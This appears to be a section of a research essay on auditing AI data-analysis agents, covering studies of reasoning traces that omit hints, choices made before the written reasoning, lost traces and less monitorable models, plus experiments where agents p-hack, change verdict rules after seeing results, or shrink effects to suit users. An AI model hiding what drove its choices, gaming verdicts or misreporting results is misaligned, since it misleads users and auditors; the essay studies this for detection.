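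*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledge hints in their reasoning. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and language models judged whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

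The models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to authority but only 35.5% of those that suggested the model had given the same answer before. These percentages are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The range between models greatly affects what an auditor can conclude from a trace with no sign of data-driven choice. Suppose half of all agents test the largest gap, like agent B, and half always test Year 5 boys, like agent A. Suppose also that only agents like B ever write that they chose a group for its gap. The table shows what an auditor can conclude when an agent hasn't written this.

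| Share of B-type agents that write down their real reason | Chance that a silent agent is B-type | False-positive rate among silent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 23% |
| 39.7% | 38% | 18% |
| 89.9% | 9% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% |

Silence in the written reasoning would be fairly reassuring at the highest rate in Young's experiment, but would hardly change the auditor's opinion at the lowest. A written admission is more useful at either rate, because the auditor then knows that the p-value needs a correction.

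Nobody has shown that these rates apply to data analysis. An agent might mention a summary table more readily than a leaked answer key, since using the table is ordinary work. But models may also leave out influences that seem harmless. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A table of differences is a helpful hint to an agent looking for an effect, so the agent may not mention it.

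*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of testing traces, arguing that a trace can be faithful to the model's reasoning without naming the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only in a final check, after reaching its answer in another way, so searching for the hint's wording can mislead. Its experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind current agents.

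This is a good reason not to call every trace that omits an influence dishonest. The reading agent's belief that older boys often lag in reading may have contributed to its choice. But the false-positive rate depends on whether the scores affected that choice. If the agent leaves that out, the auditor lacks the most important fact, even if every reason the agent wrote down played a part.

### Choices settled before the writing

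An agent may also settle on an analysis first and write the reasoning afterwards. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut off each trace at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A small trained classifier, called a probe, read the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes internally.
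- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the trace, but the model that read only the text could not identify the answer until much later. On graduate-level science questions, which take several steps, DeepSeek-R1's written progress toward the answer matched its internal progress. GPT-OSS's written progress lagged behind its internal progress on both sets, though by less on the harder set.

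Some of the early writing was genuine. When a model backtracked or reported a sudden realisation, the probe usually detected large changes in the model's predicted answer during the same response.

Picking the largest of ten printed differences is much closer to an easy question than a hard one. The reading agent may have settled on Year 5 boys as soon as it received the table, before writing its paragraph about why a programme might help them. Choosing between regressions with ten control variables takes more work, so the steps are more likely to appear in the text.

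Researchers at Anthropic have also changed choices that a model made without writing them down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word later. Researchers can use it to list words that are active inside the model, including ones it never writes.

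Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "soccer" was at the top of the list. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby".

Another experiment comes closer to choosing an analysis. The model saw a series of earlier choices between A and B, and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to repeat its last choice or switch, and could answer with only one letter. Before it answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", matching the strategy the outcome called for. Swapping the patterns for these words reversed the model's choice. The strategy therefore affected the answer, although the model wrote nothing about it.

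Models can also do arithmetic without writing out the steps. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive stages of its processing. Predicting the sign change in the national income example takes fewer steps than this calculation, so a similar agent could probably do it without leaving anything in the trace.

These experiments show that models can make choices without writing them down, but they don't show how often agents do this in data analysis. The interventions also fail fairly often. On questions with one unwritten intermediate step, replacing that step produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

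The lens misses some of what a model uses, so finding no sign of a choice with it would not show that the agent made none. In one test, a model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right place, although the lens showed no character count. The lens also requires access to the model's internal activations. A provider could use it on its own models, but a school district paying to use a model over the internet generally could not.

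Traces may become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were also alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

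### Reasoning that nobody keeps

Even when a model writes down an influence, that record may be lost, because many reasoning models produce a long trace followed by a short answer, and a user may save only the answer. To measure this loss, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) took 10,506 cases in which models had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

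| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answer did not mention the hint in about two-thirds of cases. In about one in eight cases, neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned it. The most extreme model was GPT-OSS-120B, which used hint-related words in its reasoning in 93% of cases but in none of its 819 answers.

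Such words appear in the reasoning in 88% of cases, which probably overestimates how often models acknowledge a hint. The search counted common words such as "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons, although it would also have missed paraphrases. The difference between reasoning and answers is probably too large to come only from the choice of search words.

Some providers give customers only a summary of the reasoning. A summary of the reading agent's trace might read "examined subgroup differences and tested Year 5 boys", which is accurate but omits that the agent picked the boys because their gap stood out. The provider may have a fuller record than its customer. OpenAI, for example, monitors complete chains of thought when it uses Astra internally. An auditor should find out whether a "reasoning trace" is the original text or a summary before drawing conclusions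 from what is missing.

### How to test for each failure

Researchers would need to change the hint experiments to measure how often agents leave an analysis choice unwritten. They could make a second version of the reading file that swaps the scores of Year 5 boys and Year 2 girls, so that the girls now have the largest gap, and give each version to 100 fresh copies of the agent.

Suppose 80 copies choose Year 5 boys with the original file and only 10 do so with the altered one. The scores then account for about 70 of the 80 choices. If only 30 of the 80 traces mention the size of the gap, at least 40 agents chose because of the scores without writing it down. Without looking inside the model, the researchers would learn how reliably they can infer, for this task, that a reason missing from a trace didn't affect the choice. They could repeat the test with agents that must fill in a decision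 record, to see whether those agents write down more of their real reasons.

Testing for misleading reasons requires a change that affects the result but leaves the stated reason equally valid. In the immigration study, researchers could reverse the coding of the welfare answers but keep the labels, so that answers labeled "support" mean "oppose" and vice versa. Every ordinary regression estimate would change sign but keep the same size and standard error, and differences between countries would be just as serious a problem.

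The researchers would restart pro-immigration agents many times from just after the first regression, half with the original data and half with the reversed data. If the agents raised confounding after 90% of negative estimates but only 30% of positive ones, their concern would be statistically sound but selective, which no one could tell from a single trace. The researchers would have to disguise the country names, because an agent might otherwise notice that the answers contradict what it learned in training.

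To measure how much of the written reasoning is lost in later records, researchers could compare the full trace with the provider's summary and the final report from the same run. Human readers would mark every analysis that the agent considered and rejected in the trace, then count how many also appear in the summary and the report. This requires either an open-weight model or a provider willing to share the original text. The agent runs that Balaji and colleagues examined already include reasoning traces, scripts and reports, so they could compare traces with reports by extending their method to analyses that agents discussed but never ran.

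## How far unlogged choices change results

The 40.1% false-positive rate applies to agent B, which always tests the largest gap it can see. Real agents may do this only occasionally, and they may distort results just as much with analyses they run and log. Several teams have given agents the same data with different prompts and compared the reports. The teams didn't set out to measure unlogged choices, but their results give some idea of how much those choices matter.

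### Beliefs before and after the first results

Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. They ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, 160 in all. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The researchers did not prompt any agent to find a particular result.

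On immigration, the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points, in their average estimates of how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028, but that is only a correlation because nobody assigned the teams their views. The agents, by contrast, differed only in their prompts. Their results also looked far more certain, with a gap in Z-statistics of 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

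When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, the agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Both groups must have been choosing among chance patterns, as agent B does. But the test used only one shuffled version of the data, so it doesn't show how often such agents would report a false effect.

In the first round, before the agents saw any estimates, the gap was close to zero on all four questions. This is reassuring because the agents already had their beliefs, a description of the variables and whatever they had learned in training. If they had used these to forecast which measures would favour their side, and picked those measures, a gap should have appeared in that round.

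But the first-round figure is an average over ten models, and agents were instructed to vary their methods. An agent that can fit only one model has to choose a single method. When these agents had to pick one model at the end, they did favour results that matched their beliefs, but by then they had seen 100 results. Nobody knows what they would have picked if the first round had allowed only one model.

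The gap then widened over the next nine rounds because of how the agents chose which models to fit. Before each round, each agent picked ten models after seeing its earlier results. Each round's figure averages all the models fitted, so the widening can't come from running many models and reporting only the best. Every agent left a log of 100 models, but the log omits the models it considered and dropped, so these choices are unlogged. The gap grew again when each agent chose its final model, but an auditor can compare that model with the other 99 in the log.

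Agents with pro-immigration beliefs had 2.2 times the odds of using migration flows, the measure that tended to give positive estimates. Across all the choices Miao and colleagues recorded, each group tended to favour the options that supported its side. A statistical model trained on the logged analyses could also predict whether an analysis gave a positive estimate from its description alone. It scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent sees far fewer results than that model did but could learn some of the same patterns in a few rounds.

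However, the agents don't seem to have foreseen the effect of every choice. One pro-immigration agent responded to its negative estimates by deciding to add country fixed effects, but across all the analyses these made a positive estimate *less* likely, so they were a poor choice if the agent was trying to avoid a negative result. This is only one passage, but it fits the first-round result and suggests that agents are guided more by results they have seen than by forecasts.

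Besides stating a belief, the prompts instructed agents with opposing views to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, and to recall their perspective at the start of every round. An ordinary user who mentions an opinion once would probably have less influence.

Little of this was visible in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) and passed both sides at similar rates. Human reviewers passed, by majority, 31 of a sample of 40 analyses. These reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model and could not have known about the other 99 models.

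### Agents with orders to search

The auditor that Bertran and colleagues used had full transcripts and passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). The runs covered three datasets, four language models and five prompts.

| Prompt | What it told the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and the data should confirm it | 22% |
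| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Do the same, achieve it by any means and don't mention this in the report | 57% |

The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the last prompt than with the first, depending on the dataset. The last prompt ordered agents to p-hack, use one-sided tests and ignore corrections for multiple testing, so this difference should not be attributed to an analyst's expectations. The share differed only modestly between agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true and those that expected it to be false.

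Miao and colleagues cite a study with a similar pattern, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026) by Samuel Asher and colleagues. According to Miao and colleagues, explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while standard or directional framing produced only modest shifts.

The audit results suggest that search is easier to catch when it leaves logged runs. The auditor rejected more than half of the agents told to search, and its comments often mentioned the search. Excluding the rejected agents narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. An agent that had searched in a summary table and then run one test would have given the auditor much less to object to. The experiment can't show how many agents did this, because all of them could run as many analyses as their time allowed.

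Bertran and colleagues also report a case in which undocumented choices hardly mattered. They gave agents one human team's written specification from a study of football referees and let the agents fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the conclusion did not change. The specification had already fixed the main features of the analysis, which left the agents little freedom. This was only one specification, and others may leave more important choices open.

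### The rule that turns estimates into a verdict

An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using Claude Code and Codex and the same survey on immigration and welfare. Each agent wrote a plan, ran its analyses and wrote a conclusion, 20 times with an ordinary prompt and 20 times with an added instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

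Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs with the ordinary prompt and in 18 with the added instruction. Its estimates changed much less, although it used quite different models.

| Claude Code, 20 runs with each prompt | Ordinary prompt | Told to select supportive results |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates that were negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Plans that stated a rule for the verdict | 11 | 8 |
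| Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |
| Verdicts of "support" | 2 | 18 |
| "Support" among runs without a rule in the plan | 2 of 9 | At least 10 of 12 |
| "Support" among runs with a rule in the plan | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |

The last row follows from the two above it. If at least 10 of the 18 favourable verdicts came from the 12 runs without a rule, the other 8 runs must have produced between 6 and 8.

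Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to agents leaving out the rule rather than weakening it. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If the instruction had only raised the number of plans without a rule from 9 to 12, and those runs had still declared support two times in nine, about three runs would have declared support instead of 18. Most runs with a rule in the plan also declared support. Since only two conclusions quoted a planned rule, at least six runs stated a rule in the plan but left it out of the conclusion.

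Three runs loosened their standards. One introduced a new rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction. Because all 18 came from the same survey, a single chance pattern could have pushed most of them the same way. Another run counted estimates instead of relying on its planned main test, a combined measure that was not significant. The third treated p = 0.10 as good enough.

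A verdict rule is easy to overlook because changing it requires no new analysis. Suppose an agent tests the effect of immigration on six welfare questions, and the true effect on all of them is zero. If the six results are independent and normally distributed, and "significant" means a two-sided p ≤ 0.05, the verdict's false-positive rate depends only on the rule.

| The agent declares support if | False-positive rate |
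|---|---|
| At least four estimates are negative and significant | Under 0.001% |
| At least one estimate is negative and significant | 14.1% |
| At least four estimates are negative, significant or not | 34.4% |
| The results satisfy any of these rules | 41.6% |

The run log would contain the same six regressions whichever rule the agent used. An agent that picks its rule after reading the output would be wrong in about 42% of such studies, even if it ran nothing extra and reported every number correctly. In practice, answers to welfare questions are correlated, which would make the rule requiring one significant result less lenient than the table suggests and the rule counting negative estimates more lenient.

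*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, describes two Claude Code plans for the immigration question, one with a strict rule for declaring support and one with a looser rule. The strict plan, written with the ordinary prompt, required four of six separate results to be significant and three of ten further checks to agree. The looser plan, written by an agent with an anti-immigration belief in its prompt, required only a significant combined result and four estimates with the right sign. The second agent got p = 0.050 and declared support, but its result would not have met the first agent's rule.

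An agent can put the rule in the run log by having its script print the verdict, so any later change to the rule leaves a record.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a biased verdict. None of Codex's 20 ordinary plans included one, yet only three runs ended in a verdict of support. When Codex was told to select supportive results, the number rose only to five. The two agents used different models and different software, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model or the software made Codex more resistant.

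### Why belief had different effects

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that only stated the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. It had no detectable effect on either agent. Claude Code's average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and its favourable verdicts rose from two to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 20 runs. Codex's estimates were just as stable, and its favourable verdicts went from three to four.

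Differences in method may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Miao and colleagues, who used data from the same survey. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger difference than comparing agents with one belief to agents with none. They also reminded agents of their perspective in every round. Perhaps most importantly, they measured the one estimate that each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run. If an agent fits 50 models and then emphasises the most convenient one, the average hardly changes.

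The studies also used different models. Miao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their main results, and Alizadeh and colleagues used the later Opus 4.7. With newer models, Gunsilius and colleagues found that personas no longer led to different conclusions. An opinion in the prompt may therefore affect conclusions less than it did. An explicit request for a certain result can still have a large effect, as the 18 favourable verdicts from Opus 4.7 show.

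### Pressure on data with a known answer

Nobody knows the right answer in these studies of immigration, so Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger. They built in price rises of 8%, 10% and 7% in three departments and none in three others. Fourteen models analysed the data with one of three prompts, in which the user wanted to determine the effect, to show that prices rose or to show that they didn't. The experiment also used a second version of the data, about shops, and produced 2,160 responses in total.

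When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, several of the strongest models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4) reported much smaller effects, although they were among the most accurate with the neutral prompt. Allen and Peterson conclude that the ability to see several valid approaches may also make a model more responsive to what the user wants. The data supported very different correct estimates because the effects grew over time. A correct average over the whole period after the merger was about 2%, while the effect across all departments by the end was 4.17%.

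Some of the shift in these estimates may come from the models' stated conclusions rather than their regressions, because Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model ran the same regression with both prompts and got 1.8% each time, but reported "no effect" to the user who wanted none, its estimate for that user would be recorded as zero. Finding out how much of the shift arose this way would require comparing the regression outputs with the conclusions, as Alizadeh and colleagues did.

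The effect in these data was real, so the experiment measures how easily an agent can be persuaded to hide or exaggerate a true effect, not how often it invents one. The models could also run code without limit, and Allen and Peterson judged the final responses rather than counting the analyses tried. A smaller estimate could therefore come from a long logged search, one well-chosen test or the wording of the conclusion.

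### An experiment with one run

All four experiments let agents run many analyses, and none varied whether the agents could see the outcomes before choosing one. A direct test would allow each agent a single run on data without an effect, and decide at random what it sees first. The reading trial would suit this well:

1. The researchers generate a new file for every agent, with 400 pupils, ten subgroups and a programme that does nothing. The data are new, so no agent can remember the results.
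2. They assign each agent at random to one of three groups. One group sees only the column names and subgroup sizes. Another also sees the real table of ten differences. The last sees a table that looks the same but comes from scrambled programme labels.
3. Each agent reasons for as long as it likes and submits one test. It can't run any other code.
4. The software runs the test on the real file and records whether p ≤ 0.05.

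One group gets a scrambled table because any table might encourage agents to look at subgroups. That would change which tests they choose but not the false-positive rate, as in a blind analysis.

| What the agent sees | Agent that ignores the differences | Agent that tests the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 5% | 5% |
| Real table | 5% | 40.1% |
| Scrambled table | 5% | 5% |

A real population of agents would probably fall between these extremes. If a share *s* of the agents tests the largest difference and the rest ignore the table, the false-positive rate with the real table is 5% + 35.1% × *s*. A rate of 15% would mean about 28% of the agents behaved like agent B. The run logs would be equally short in all three groups, so any false positives above the 5% rate would come from choices made without a logged run.

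About 25 agents per group would be enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 40%, but distinguishing 5% from 10% would take about 435 per group. Three groups of 435 would cost about $2,200 at $1.68 per run, the price Miao and colleagues paid for a run with 100 models. Agents that run only one test should cost less.

To compare unlogged choices with logged ones, the researchers could add a group of agents that sees the real table and can run unlimited tests. The file would need more variables, such as attendance and a second outcome, because an agent with only ten subgroups gains almost nothing from running tests whose results it can already guess. Suppose the false-positive rate is 20% with one run and 50% with unlimited runs, compared with an expected 5%. Agents limited to one logged test would then produce a third as many excess errors as agents with unlimited runs (15 points versus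 45).

The researchers could also let half of the agents write their own verdicts and apply p ≤ 0.05 automatically for the other half. Any additional false positives among the agents that write their own verdicts would come from the choice of rule. Repeating the whole experiment with a neutral prompt and with one that asks for a positive result would show whether pressure mainly affects the choice of test or the verdict.

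Limiting agents to one run may change how they behave. An agent that would normally try five models might study the table more carefully if it knew it had only one attempt. The experiment would then overstate how much agents choose in their reasoning during ordinary work. Researchers could check this by telling only some agents about the limit in advance and letting the others find out after they submit their first test.
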